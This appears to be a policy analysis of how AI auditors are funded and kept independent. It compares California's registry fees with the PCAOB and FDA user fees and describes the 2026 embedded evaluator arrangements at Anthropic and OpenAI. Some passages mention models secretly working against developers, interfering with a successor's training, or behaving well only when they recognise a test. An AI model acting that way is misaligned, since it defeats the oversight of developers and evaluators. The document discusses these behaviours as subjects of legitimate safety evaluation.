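| Registered auditors | Yearly fee if the programme costs $5 million | Yearly fee if it costs $10 million |
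|---|---|---|
| 50 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 200 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| 500 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The two-person firm would pay 25% to 50% of its income if there were 50 registrants, but 2.5% to 5% if there were 500, which it could probably afford.

These figures are only a rough guide to what auditors will pay, because the estimate was for the July 9, 2025 version of the bill. The enacted law also covers voluntary audits, which should bring in more registrants to share the cost, but it gives the agency some extra work, such as handling contested removals. The total could be higher or lower than the estimate.

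The law also caps the fees but sets no minimum, so the agency could charge $2,000 and ask the legislature to cover the rest from taxes. It will need other money at the start anyway, because it has to build the system before January 2029, when auditors must start registering.

Accountants may pay for two regulators, because their own licensing board will investigate complaints about their AI audits. The California Board of Accountancy warned in 2025 that overlapping responsibilities could raise the cost of carrying out the law. The act gives the registration money to the agency and sets none aside for the board's investigations.

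### The same bill sent to six developers

If six large AI developers shared the $5 million to $10 million equally, each would pay about $830,000 to $1.7 million a year. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in Illinois's audit law, that would be 0.17% to 0.33% of revenue. The cost would not force any auditor out of the market.

Another argument is fairness. Kalkar and colleagues cite economic research showing that companies in risky activities know more about the risks than outsiders, yet may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. Making these companies pay for verification would correct some of that. However, many of the auditors on California's list will examine hiring tools or medical software, and it is less obvious why six frontier developers should pay to supervise that work. Kalkar and colleagues propose that other companies that use AI contribute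 as the market grows.

A levy on developers could be harder to pass in California than a fee on auditors. Under the state constitution, each payer's share of a regulatory fee must be reasonably related to the burden the payer creates or the benefit the payer receives. A charge that fails this test generally counts as a tax, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Developers could argue that a levy on them fails the test because a registry regulates only auditors.

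A ballot initiative proposed in California would impose a larger levy to fund a new commission, which would regulate frontier AI companies and certify independent evaluators. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the state legislature on budgets, expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Companies would pay a registration fee that rises with their revenue in California, then up to 0.5% of that revenue each year. A company with $1 billion in California revenue would owe up to $5 million a year. The state could lend the commission up to $10 million to get started, and the commission would repay the loan with interest within three years of the first annual levy.

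In some cases the levy would depend on what a company spends on AI research in California. Such a levy would be easier to avoid than a charge on sales, because a company can move a laboratory to another state and keep its Californian customers. The commission would also keep the civil penalties it collects, which could reach 20% of a company's revenue in the state for certain violations. An agency funded partly by fines has a financial reason to impose them, and its income falls when companies comply. A scheme can avoid both problems by sending fines to the general budget.

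Kalkar and colleagues suggest that each company's share of a levy should take into account the expected workload, including material changes to a model and the complexity of the assessment. This is fairer than using revenue alone if one developer releases one model a year and another releases six. But if a developer pays more each time it reports a material change, it has a reason to call the change minor.

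### How listed companies pay for the PCAOB

The PCAOB, which supervises the auditors of US listed companies, gets almost all its money from those companies and very little from auditors. The PCAOB's *2025 Budget by Cost Category* sets spending at $399.7 million. The board subtracted $1.3 million that audit firms had paid in fees the year before, and a net $23.5 million for interest, other income, changes to its reserve and corrections to earlier estimates. That left $374.9 million to collect through a levy called the accounting support fee. Listed companies and investment funds owed $346.1 million of this, and securities brokers and dealers owed the rest.

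Supervising auditors costs much more than listing them. The division that registers and inspects audit firms accounted for $177 million of the budget, at least 17 times the estimate for California's registry. California's act doesn't require routine inspections. If the state added them, it would need much more money than it could raise in fees from a few hundred auditors.

#### Dividing and collecting the fee

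According to PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each company's share is its average monthly stock market value in the previous year divided by the total for all the companies that pay. A company that made up 0.1% of the total in 2025 would have owed about $346,000. Investment funds count at 10% of their value. Companies worth $75 million or less and funds worth $500 million or less generally pay nothing.

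Because the PCAOB's levy is based on market value, the largest companies pay most of it. In the PCAOB's early years, Euromoney reported that just under two-thirds of the companies would pay $1,000 or less, while the top 1,000 would pay 87% of the total. Market value would be a poor basis for a levy on AI developers, since some are private and others belong to companies that earn most of their money elsewhere. AI revenue or AI spending would be a better basis.

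PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* states that failing to pay the fee violates the law. An auditor also generally may not sign a clean opinion on the accounts of a company whose payment is overdue. Listed companies need that opinion, so they have a strong reason to pay. An AI scheme could copy this rule where the law requires an audit, but in a voluntary scheme a company could respond by skipping the audit.

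Audit firms pay only what it costs to process their applications and reports. PCAOB's *Application Fees* lists a charge of $500 for a firm with fewer than 50 listed clients and $390,000 for one with more than 1,000. PCAOB's *Annual Fee* lists yearly charges of $100,000 for the largest firms, $25,000 for the next group and $500 for everyone else. Even a small yearly fee helps keep a register accurate. A notice from the SEC describes the procedure the PCAOB adopted for removing firms whose failure to file reports and pay shows that they have closed or become inactive.

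#### Who controls the budget

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, must approve both the PCAOB's budget and the fee. The fee may not exceed the expenses that the law allows the board to recover. SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes how this worked for the 2026 budget:

1. In March 2025 the PCAOB sent the SEC an outlook for the coming year, and the SEC replied with guidance on the budget.
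2. The PCAOB submitted a preliminary budget with its reasons, which SEC staff reviewed in a series of meetings.
3. The SEC sent a formal response on November 26.
4. The PCAOB adopted the budget at an open meeting on December 19.
5. The SEC approved the budget and the fee on January 22, 2026.

Companies must pay the PCAOB's fee even if they dislike an inspection, and the board can't raise its own income at will. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes SEC Chair Paul Atkins, who said the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies and called the SEC's supervision a crucial check on the board's authority over audit firms.

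This check also gives the SEC a lot of power over the board. The 2026 budget was $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and Thomson Reuters reported that the cut followed pressure from the SEC. The board had proposed to cut its members' pay by 20%, but according to CFO Brew (2026) the final cuts were 52% for the chair and 42% for the other members. Mark Koziel, head of the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, noted that the SEC had invited applications for all five board seats before they were vacant. In November, Umesh (2026) reported in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board had adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval.

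The cuts may have removed waste, and a smaller budget doesn't prove that inspections got worse. Still, a levy on industry doesn't protect an overseer from politics if a political appointee approves the amount. Pay would be a particular problem in AI because the overseer would compete with developers for staff. Kara Stein, a PCAOB member, defended the board's legal power to match private-sector salaries as essential to its work.

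A reserve gives some protection against sudden cuts or delays. The PCAOB's 2025 budget included enough money to cover the first five months of 2026. Kalkar and colleagues also want the law to set rules in advance for refilling such a reserve.

### Drug-review fees

American drug companies have helped pay for the review of their products since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. In the 2026 fiscal year, a company paid the Food and Drug Administration about $4.7 million to review an application with clinical data. It also paid about $440,000 a year for each approved product. A small company can get a waiver for its first application.

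A company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Around 80% of the fee revenue comes from yearly charges on approved products, but approving more products does little to raise the total. The law sets a target for total revenue, and the FDA sets fees by dividing that target by the expected number of applications and products, so an extra approval mostly lowers what other companies pay.

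The industry has more influence over the conditions attached to the money. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates goals with drug companies, such as deciding on 90% of standard applications within ten months. The current law expires in September 2027. The fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, so the agency would have to lay off many reviewers if Congress let the fees lapse. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set level, which stops legislators from replacing all the tax money with industry money.

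#### Did the fees make reviews faster?

Reviews became much faster after 1992. *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (Government Accountability Office, 2002) found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The fees had allowed the FDA to hire more reviewers.

Tax money might have sped up FDA drug approvals as much as fees did. Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, linked faster approvals to the number of FDA staff and found that the amount of funding mattered more than its source. An AI registry with a backlog would probably also benefit from more staff, however they were funded.

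#### Did they make the FDA more lenient?

The evidence on leniency is mixed. The Government Accountability Office compared how often companies withdrew drugs for safety reasons in the eight years before the fees began and the eight years after. The rate rose only from 3.1% to 3.5%, but the difference was larger over some shorter periods. Withdrawals are rare, so a few drugs can change the result.

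In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that the FDA approved many drugs in the last two months before the review deadlines that came with the fees, and that these drugs were later more likely to have safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed how the study had classified some drugs, but a later analysis by Carpenter and other researchers found a similar pattern.

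Faster drug approval also helps patients, and it can be worthwhile even if it causes some additional harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access under the fee laws saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, compared with at most 56,000 lost to unsafe drugs.

The findings on FDA deadlines suggest that an AI oversight body should be careful about promising quick decisions in exchange for fees. If it has 60 days to decide whether to admit an auditor and still has doubts on day 59, it should be able to extend the review without losing the fee. The comparison is limited because the FDA judges products itself, while an AI oversight body may judge only auditors.

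### Signs that the funding is going wrong

A flat fee can rise quickly if auditors start to leave. Suppose a registry costs $5 million a year and 200 auditors pay $25,000 each. If 80 leave because of the fee, the other 120 have to pay about $42,000 each. If half of those then leave, the fee reaches about $83,000. The oversight body may respond by admitting weak auditors or overlooking misconduct to keep enough payers. A sharp rise in fees while the programme's costs stay the same is an early sign of this problem.

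An oversight body that charges for each certificate loses income when it issues fewer of them. If it charges $20,000 per certificate and records 100 a year, it earns $2 million. If it then expels a lax auditor responsible for 40 of them, and those companies don't get certified through another auditor, it loses $800,000. Charging for each application is safer because rejected applicants pay too, although the body still has a reason to attract applicants. The FDA's method of fixing the total first and then dividing it among fee payers further weakens the link between income and approvals. Outsiders can check for this problem by comparing the body's income with its number of approvals over several years.

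Small auditors may leave the market because the fee is too high, but also because supervision is working. Raji and colleagues cited evidence that PCAOB inspections drove out weaker audit firms, and the PCAOB's $500 fees for small firms are too low to explain much of that. Small AI auditors in California will have other costs besides the registration fee. They must keep audit records for at least ten years, and a Senate committee warned in an analysis on CalMatters that lawsuits over harmful AI could involve them as expert witnesses or even co-defendants.

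The agency could ask departing auditors why they are leaving and compare their complaint records with those of auditors that stay. If those leaving have good records and blame the fee, a lower rate for small firms would be a cheap way to keep them. Letting 100 small auditors pay $500 instead of $25,000 would cost the registry $2.45 million a year, which larger auditors, developers or taxpayers would have to make up.

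## Rules that keep auditors independent

Even an auditor that doesn't depend on a developer's fees may hope for a job there, or may have helped design the safeguards it is checking. An oversight body can check these ties separately, and each has its own usual rule:

| Source of influence | Usual rule | What the rule prevents | What it costs when experts are few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No fee tied to the result, no shares in the auditee, and a cap on revenue from one client | Auditors who gain from a favourable report or can't afford to lose the client | Small auditors may have too few clients to stay under the cap |
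| Employment | A cooling-off period before and after the audit | Leniency towards a past or future employer | Specialists may avoid audit work to keep their options open |
| Auditing one's own work | A ban on consulting for the auditee | Auditors who grade their own advice | Developers lose advice from people who know the problems best |
| Long familiarity | Rotation of firms or staff | Auditors who stop asking hard questions | Each new auditor has to learn the company from scratch |
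| Scope and access | The auditor chooses the tests and has a right to the evidence | Developers who steer auditors away from trouble | More staff handle sensitive material, and experts spend longer on each audit |
| Publication | The auditee can't veto a report | Buried findings | Specialists spend time negotiating over trade secrets |
| Social and intellectual ties | Disclosure, and recusal from some audits | Favours to friends, and shared blind spots | A strict rule could exclude much of the field |

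### Money

An honest auditor loses nothing under a ban on fees tied to the result, like the one in California's SB 813. A ban on owning shares is harder for AI auditors to meet, because many specialists used to work for frontier developers and received part of their pay in shares. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a common compromise. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, recuses anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. The firm can still do the evaluation if it has enough other staff.

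Revenue caps could exclude specialist firms. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, a firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed client for two years in a row needs an outside review of that audit. After five such years, it normally has to give up the client. A firm that audited only frontier AI developers would need at least seven of them as clients to stay under 15%, and there may not be that many available. Large accountancy practices could meet the cap easily because they have thousands of other clients. A scheme that wants specialist firms could start with a much higher cap and lower it as the market grows.

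A cap on the share of a firm's revenue that comes from one client can also fail to prevent financial pressure on an individual team. A firm with billions in revenue doesn't need the fees from any single AI developer, but the partner who runs its AI audits might depend on them.

Apollo and the nonprofit METR have opposite policies on payment. Apollo generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price, but it doesn't accept separate grants or investments from them. METR relies mainly on donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also turns down donations that employees of frontier companies make or direct. But it uses a lot of free access to the companies' models for its evaluations, research and engineering.

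Under its policy, METR has no fee to lose, but a developer could still cut off its free access. Relying on donors also limits METR's growth. Apollo's income can grow with demand, but it depends more on keeping clients happy.

### Jobs before and after an audit

Early versions of California's registration law, AB 1405, posted on CalMatters, barred auditors from accepting a job with an auditee for 12 months after finishing its audit. They also barred auditors from examining a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

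The final law has neither 12-month ban. Auditors may not look for, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit. They also may not do an audit if they have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence or objectivity. Under the law, reasonable pay for the audit is not in itself a conflict, so companies may still pay their own auditors, as they usually do.

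Suppose a biologist tests whether AI models could help someone make a weapon, and audits four of the five leading developers every year. Under the early text, she would have had to wait a year after last auditing a developer before working there. Many of the best-paid jobs in her field are at those developers, so she might have refused audit work. Under the final text, she can accept a job from a developer days after finishing its audit, provided they didn't discuss the job earlier.

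The ban on negotiating a job during the audit will stop the most blatant deals, but the auditor can still hope for an offer, which a harsh report might make less likely. Research on credit ratings suggests that such hopes do bias judgments. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts who later joined a company they had rated gave it inflated ratings before they moved. But the prospect of a better job can also encourage good work. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts, which gives analysts a reason to be accurate.

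The early ban on auditing a recent employer would also have excluded people with useful knowledge. Someone who left a developer six months ago knows where it keeps its test records and which safeguards its engineers distrust. The final law lets her use that knowledge in an audit unless her old job would reasonably be expected to bias her. No one yet knows how the state will apply this test, so a cautious firm may keep her off the audit for two years while a less careful competitor puts her in charge of it.

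**When few people are qualified to do an audit, several mild rules together can exclude most of them.** For example, 20 people might be able to do a certain test. Five worked for the developer in the past year, four others own its shares, and three others recently advised it. If a scheme excludes all of them, eight remain, and some of those will be busy. Dropping the 12-month bans therefore makes sense for the rarest skills, but California dropped them for every kind of audit. Far more people can check a hiring tool for bias, so a cooling-off period there would be less likely to cause a shortage of auditors.

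American law on company accounts has a narrower rule. An audit firm can't audit a listed company if someone from the audit team has become its chief executive or a top finance officer within the past year. An AI scheme could similarly restrict only moves by people who lead audits into senior jobs at the developer, leaving junior testers free to change jobs.

Since accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules, an accountant and a machine-learning specialist on the same California audit may have to meet different standards, even if they have the same ties to the developer.

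### Consulting and rotation

The EU's Digital Services Act sets firmer limits for the firms that audit large online platforms. An audit organisation may not:

- have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before it begins, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months after it ends;
- audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row;
- accept a fee that depends on the result.

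The auditor must also be free of other conflicts of interest and include a declaration of interests in its report. A firm that helped a platform write its assessment of risks to children in March 2026 couldn't start auditing that assessment before March 2027. But it could advise the platform on tax in the meantime, because the ban covers only services related to the matters being audited. The Act doesn't cap the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from one platform.

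One reason to separate audits from consulting is that people seldom like to report that their own advice was bad. The best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other services. Enron collapsed the next year, and Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to listed companies they audit.

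Studies disagree on how much auditors' consulting work affects their audits. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that bought relatively more consulting from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts, a possible sign of manipulated profits. But *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors with large consulting fees were no less willing to warn that a client might go out of business. Fear of lawsuits or a damaged reputation may have kept them honest. AI auditors have less reason to fear either as long as buyers can't tell good audits from bad ones.

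The evidence on rotation is less favourable to strict rules. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) examines Italy, which has long required listed companies to change audit firms. The quality of companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later, presumably because the new firm was still learning about the company. A frontier developer's training methods may be harder to learn than a manufacturer's accounts, and they change faster.

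Rotating an audit's lead partners may work better than rotating the firm. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied a Chinese rule that requires these partners to change. Auditors corrected companies' accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. The departing partner knew that a colleague would soon see the work, and the new partner brought a fresh perspective. The firm also kept its records and the rest of its team, so it didn't have to start again.

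Under the Digital Services Act's ten-year limit, no platform has to change auditors before the 2030s. Ten years is also a long time for the frontier AI industry, which barely existed ten years ago. A scheme could require a new lead auditor every three years but let the audit firm stay until there are several qualified replacements.

### Control of scope, access and publication

A developer can influence an audit by deciding what the auditor sees, even without paying or hiring anyone. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes standard contract terms to prevent companies from seeking out an auditor who will accept weaker ones. Auditors would also define their own measures and criteria instead of confirming the company's choices. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but could not unduly influence the conclusions.

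The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research groups that assess AI, published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum terms for access, independence and transparency in third-party evaluations. METR says on its *Careers* page that it contributed to the standard. A shared minimum helps small evaluators negotiate, because a developer that refuses the terms can't assume that the next evaluator will accept less. But developers don't have to agree to the standard, and an evaluator that needs access may accept weaker terms.

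Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must give auditors access to the data and premises they need, answer their questions, and refrain from hampering or unduly influencing the audit. AI evaluators usually depend on contracts for access. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models using their own methods. These groups control how they test, but OpenAI still decides which models they can test and for how long.

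Auditors' publication rights have improved recently. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided which confidential information METR could publish. By the autumn, METR had negotiated the right to publish its conclusions about Anthropic and to tell readers about anything important the company had removed.

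### Friends and shared beliefs

People who worry about dangerous AI often come from the same universities and the same few organisations, and go to the same parties. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that if METR had to follow accountants' rules, it would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the client, for example, would normally have a conflict of interest.

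A rule against close personal relationships is reasonable and imposes a fairly small burden, because it excludes individuals rather than whole organisations. A ban on every friendship would exclude much of the field and be impossible to enforce. Auditors could instead tell the oversight body about their close ties, and it could keep them off the relevant audits without publishing details of their private lives.

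Shared beliefs are harder to deal with because no one has to hide anything, and recusal won't help if the replacement holds the same beliefs. A scheme could require a second team with a different background to review important conclusions.

### The embedded assessors of late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. The two companies have since signed rather different agreements with these evaluators.

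#### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's staff had begun to receive this access. Six of them got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its results. Anthropic can require certain redactions but can't veto the results. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

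In its first large assessment under these conditions, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

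METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

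Anthropic has a different arrangement with Accenture, a consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic will pay for the work, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

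Accenture also earns money by helping other companies use AI, including Anthropic's Claude models. A serious safety problem at Anthropic could hurt that business. The consulting ban in the Digital Services Act might not cover this conflict, because it applies to services for the audited company, and these customers are other companies. A rule for AI auditors would also need to cover income from selling or installing the audited company's products.

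#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with four organisations. The organisations get access to the internal resources each assessment needs, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Its rules also include cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

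| Assessor | What it examines | Where the findings go |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), then the company's monitoring | OpenAI and the public |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation | OpenAI and the public |
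| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

External evaluators embedded at OpenAI stay for short periods. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work at the company's offices. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes many of the terms, reports that Apollo is sending six people for four months. Within the training run that OpenAI selected, METR sets its own priorities and can design its own experiments.

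OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it can redact the evidence behind the finding. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. The rule on conversations with employees is more restrictive. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says her team often ignores a safety alarm, Apollo might establish this from the alarm's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

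The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of rumours and mistakes. But it also gives OpenAI a good deal of control over what the public learns from informal conversations, which are one of the main advantages of working inside a company.

Goodfire's role looks least like an audit, since its main audience is the team it is helping. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a possible sale is a much larger temptation than an audit fee. A cooling-off rule that applies only to individuals' jobs would not cover a sale, so a scheme should also restrict auditees' purchases of their auditors.

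Many safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's safety programme fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees that it doesn't provide employee-level access, but welcomes the choice of assessors and the subjects they will study. A pilot can reasonably start with a limited scope, but that scope becomes a problem if OpenAI later presents four narrow assessments as an independent check on the whole company.

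### Does working inside a company help or corrupt an evaluator?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model come too late. A model may already have caused harm inside the company, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. And a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. An evaluator with access to training records and internal use is more likely to notice all three problems.

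METR's work at Anthropic supports this argument, because no test of a public model could have shown how Anthropic's staff numbers, computing power and use of AI had changed together.

The main worry is that evaluators who share an office with a company's staff will start to see things as the staff do. Amodei compared embedded assessors to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, where this problem has occurred. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described supervisors who were too deferential to the banks and quoted one employee who had seen colleagues fall under a bank's influence within weeks.

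But keeping supervisors at a distance from a bank can be worse than keeping them close. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) studied what happened when an American bank regulator closed some of its local offices. The banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail than similar banks. The supervisors' local knowledge seems to have mattered more than any independence they gained by leaving. However, those supervisors worked near the banks and had legal powers over them, whereas AI assessors work inside the company at its invitation.

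A bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a critical report, but Anthropic could end METR's access or decline to renew it. Gyges considers this difference decisive. METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke, and it has too few staff to check the company properly.

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considered the danger of AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own threshold for an early warning. This is some evidence against capture, but the disagreement didn't threaten a product launch, and one that did would be a much better test.

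In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and that companies don't make standard claims an auditor could confirm or reject. She therefore wants the evidence about risk to be public, so that other researchers can examine it and standards can develop. An accountant's opinion is useful without the invoices because other accountants would probably reach the same conclusion from them. Two honest, independent AI evaluators might not reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, so the redactions in METR's report are a bigger loss than they would be in a financial audit.

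Some rules could limit capture without giving up access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants but moves them after at most seven years. AI assessors could work inside a company for perhaps a year and then hand over to colleagues, who would review their conclusions. A law could guarantee access for a fixed period, so a company couldn't punish a critical report by ending the visit early. If a company redacts evidence to keep it from competitors, a government expert or a second evaluator could read the full version and state publicly whether it supports the conclusions.

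## Supervising auditors and publishing what they find

An auditor with no ties to a developer can still do a poor audit. It may choose a weak test, misread the results, or run short of time and accept the developer's assurances instead of checking them. The report may look like a good one, so an oversight body needs ways to judge the work beyond reading the report.

### Ways to find a poor audit

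| Method | What the overseer does | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| File inspection | Compares the auditor's records with its report | Skipped steps and conclusions without evidence | Wrong results in tidy records |
| Repeat testing | Has a second auditor redo the tests with the same access | Invented or mistaken results | Risks that neither auditor tested for |
| Proficiency test | Gives the auditor a case with a known answer | Lack of skill | Skilled auditors who cut corners on real jobs |
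| Complaints | Follows up reports from staff, clients and the public | Misconduct that leaves no record | Problems that no one notices or dares to report |
| Incident review | Checks past audits of a system that caused harm | Dangers that auditors overlooked | Dangers that haven't caused harm yet |

File inspection is usually the cheapest method, since the overseer needs only the auditor's records. California's AB 1405 makes it possible by requiring auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years. An inspector could also use staff records to check independence. The enacted text, as posted on CalMatters, narrows the early drafts' 12-month ban on auditing a former employer. It bars a firm from assigning anyone who, in the past 12 months, had a significant role at the auditee in the matter under audit.

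AB 1405 doesn't require developers to keep the version of the AI system that the auditor tested, so an inspector in 2032 who reads that a hiring tool passed in 2029 might have no way to repeat the test. A scheme that relies on repeat testing should make developers preserve the tested version at least until the result expires.

Kalkar and colleagues propose borrowing proficiency tests from forensic laboratories. An overseer could, for instance, give bias auditors a hiring tool that engineers had secretly built to mark down applicants over 50, and check which auditors detect the bias. Auditors take more care when they know they are being tested, so Kalkar and colleagues want to hide some tests in routine work where feasible. This would be difficult for audits of frontier developers, because an auditor working in a developer's offices will know that the job is real.

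After an incident, the overseer should judge the earlier audit by what a competent auditor could have found at the time. If it punishes auditors for every failure, they will avoid the riskiest systems.

### From choosing a case to suspending an auditor

Kalkar and colleagues combine several of these methods in a procedure for reviewing the work of independent verification organizations (IVOs):

1. The overseer selects some audits at random, some because a mistake would have serious consequences, and some because of credible complaints.
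2. It examines the work. It also periodically reviews each IVO's qualifications, conflicts of interest, security, methods and reporting.
3. It records one of three decisions: accepted, accepted with specified corrections, or materially deficient.
4. It sets a deadline for correcting minor problems. If the evidence doesn't support a conclusion, the IVO must redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense.
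5. After serious or repeated deficiencies, it stops giving the IVO new assignments and reviews its official status, which it can revoke.

The pause in step 5 protects future clients while the overseer investigates. The overseer will probably use it more readily than revocation, though a shortage of auditors can make even a pause difficult.

The procedure doesn't specify how many audits to review. Suppose an IVO does 50 audits a year, five of them badly. If the overseer picks five at random, it has about a 42% chance of seeing at least one bad audit. If it picks 15, the chance rises to about 85%. Frontier developers need so few audits that an overseer could review all of them.

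In Step 4, an IVO that redoes its work may make the same mistake again, so a different auditor should repeat the most important tests. Kalkar and colleagues would share trends in evaluators' performance only in anonymous form, so a buyer couldn't use them to find out which IVO had failed a review.

### What PCAOB inspections involve

Kalkar and colleagues partly model their procedure on the PCAOB's inspections of the auditors of US listed companies. More than 1,600 firms worldwide are registered with the PCAOB (PCAOB, 2025). Every year it inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years.

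Inspectors review a selection of each firm's audits and concentrate on certain areas, such as how the auditor checked the client's revenue. They choose most audits based on risk and some at random. The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the inspection report. A Part I.A finding means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence, but the client's accounts may still be correct.

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) must publish a report on every inspection of an audit firm, but it leaves out the names of the firm's clients. The firm sees a draft and has 30 days to challenge it. It can then ask the SEC to review the final version. Criticism of the firm's own quality controls stays private if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months.

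### What the deficiency rates show

The share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding has changed a great deal at the four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC:

| Inspection year | Big Four audits with a Part I.A finding |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

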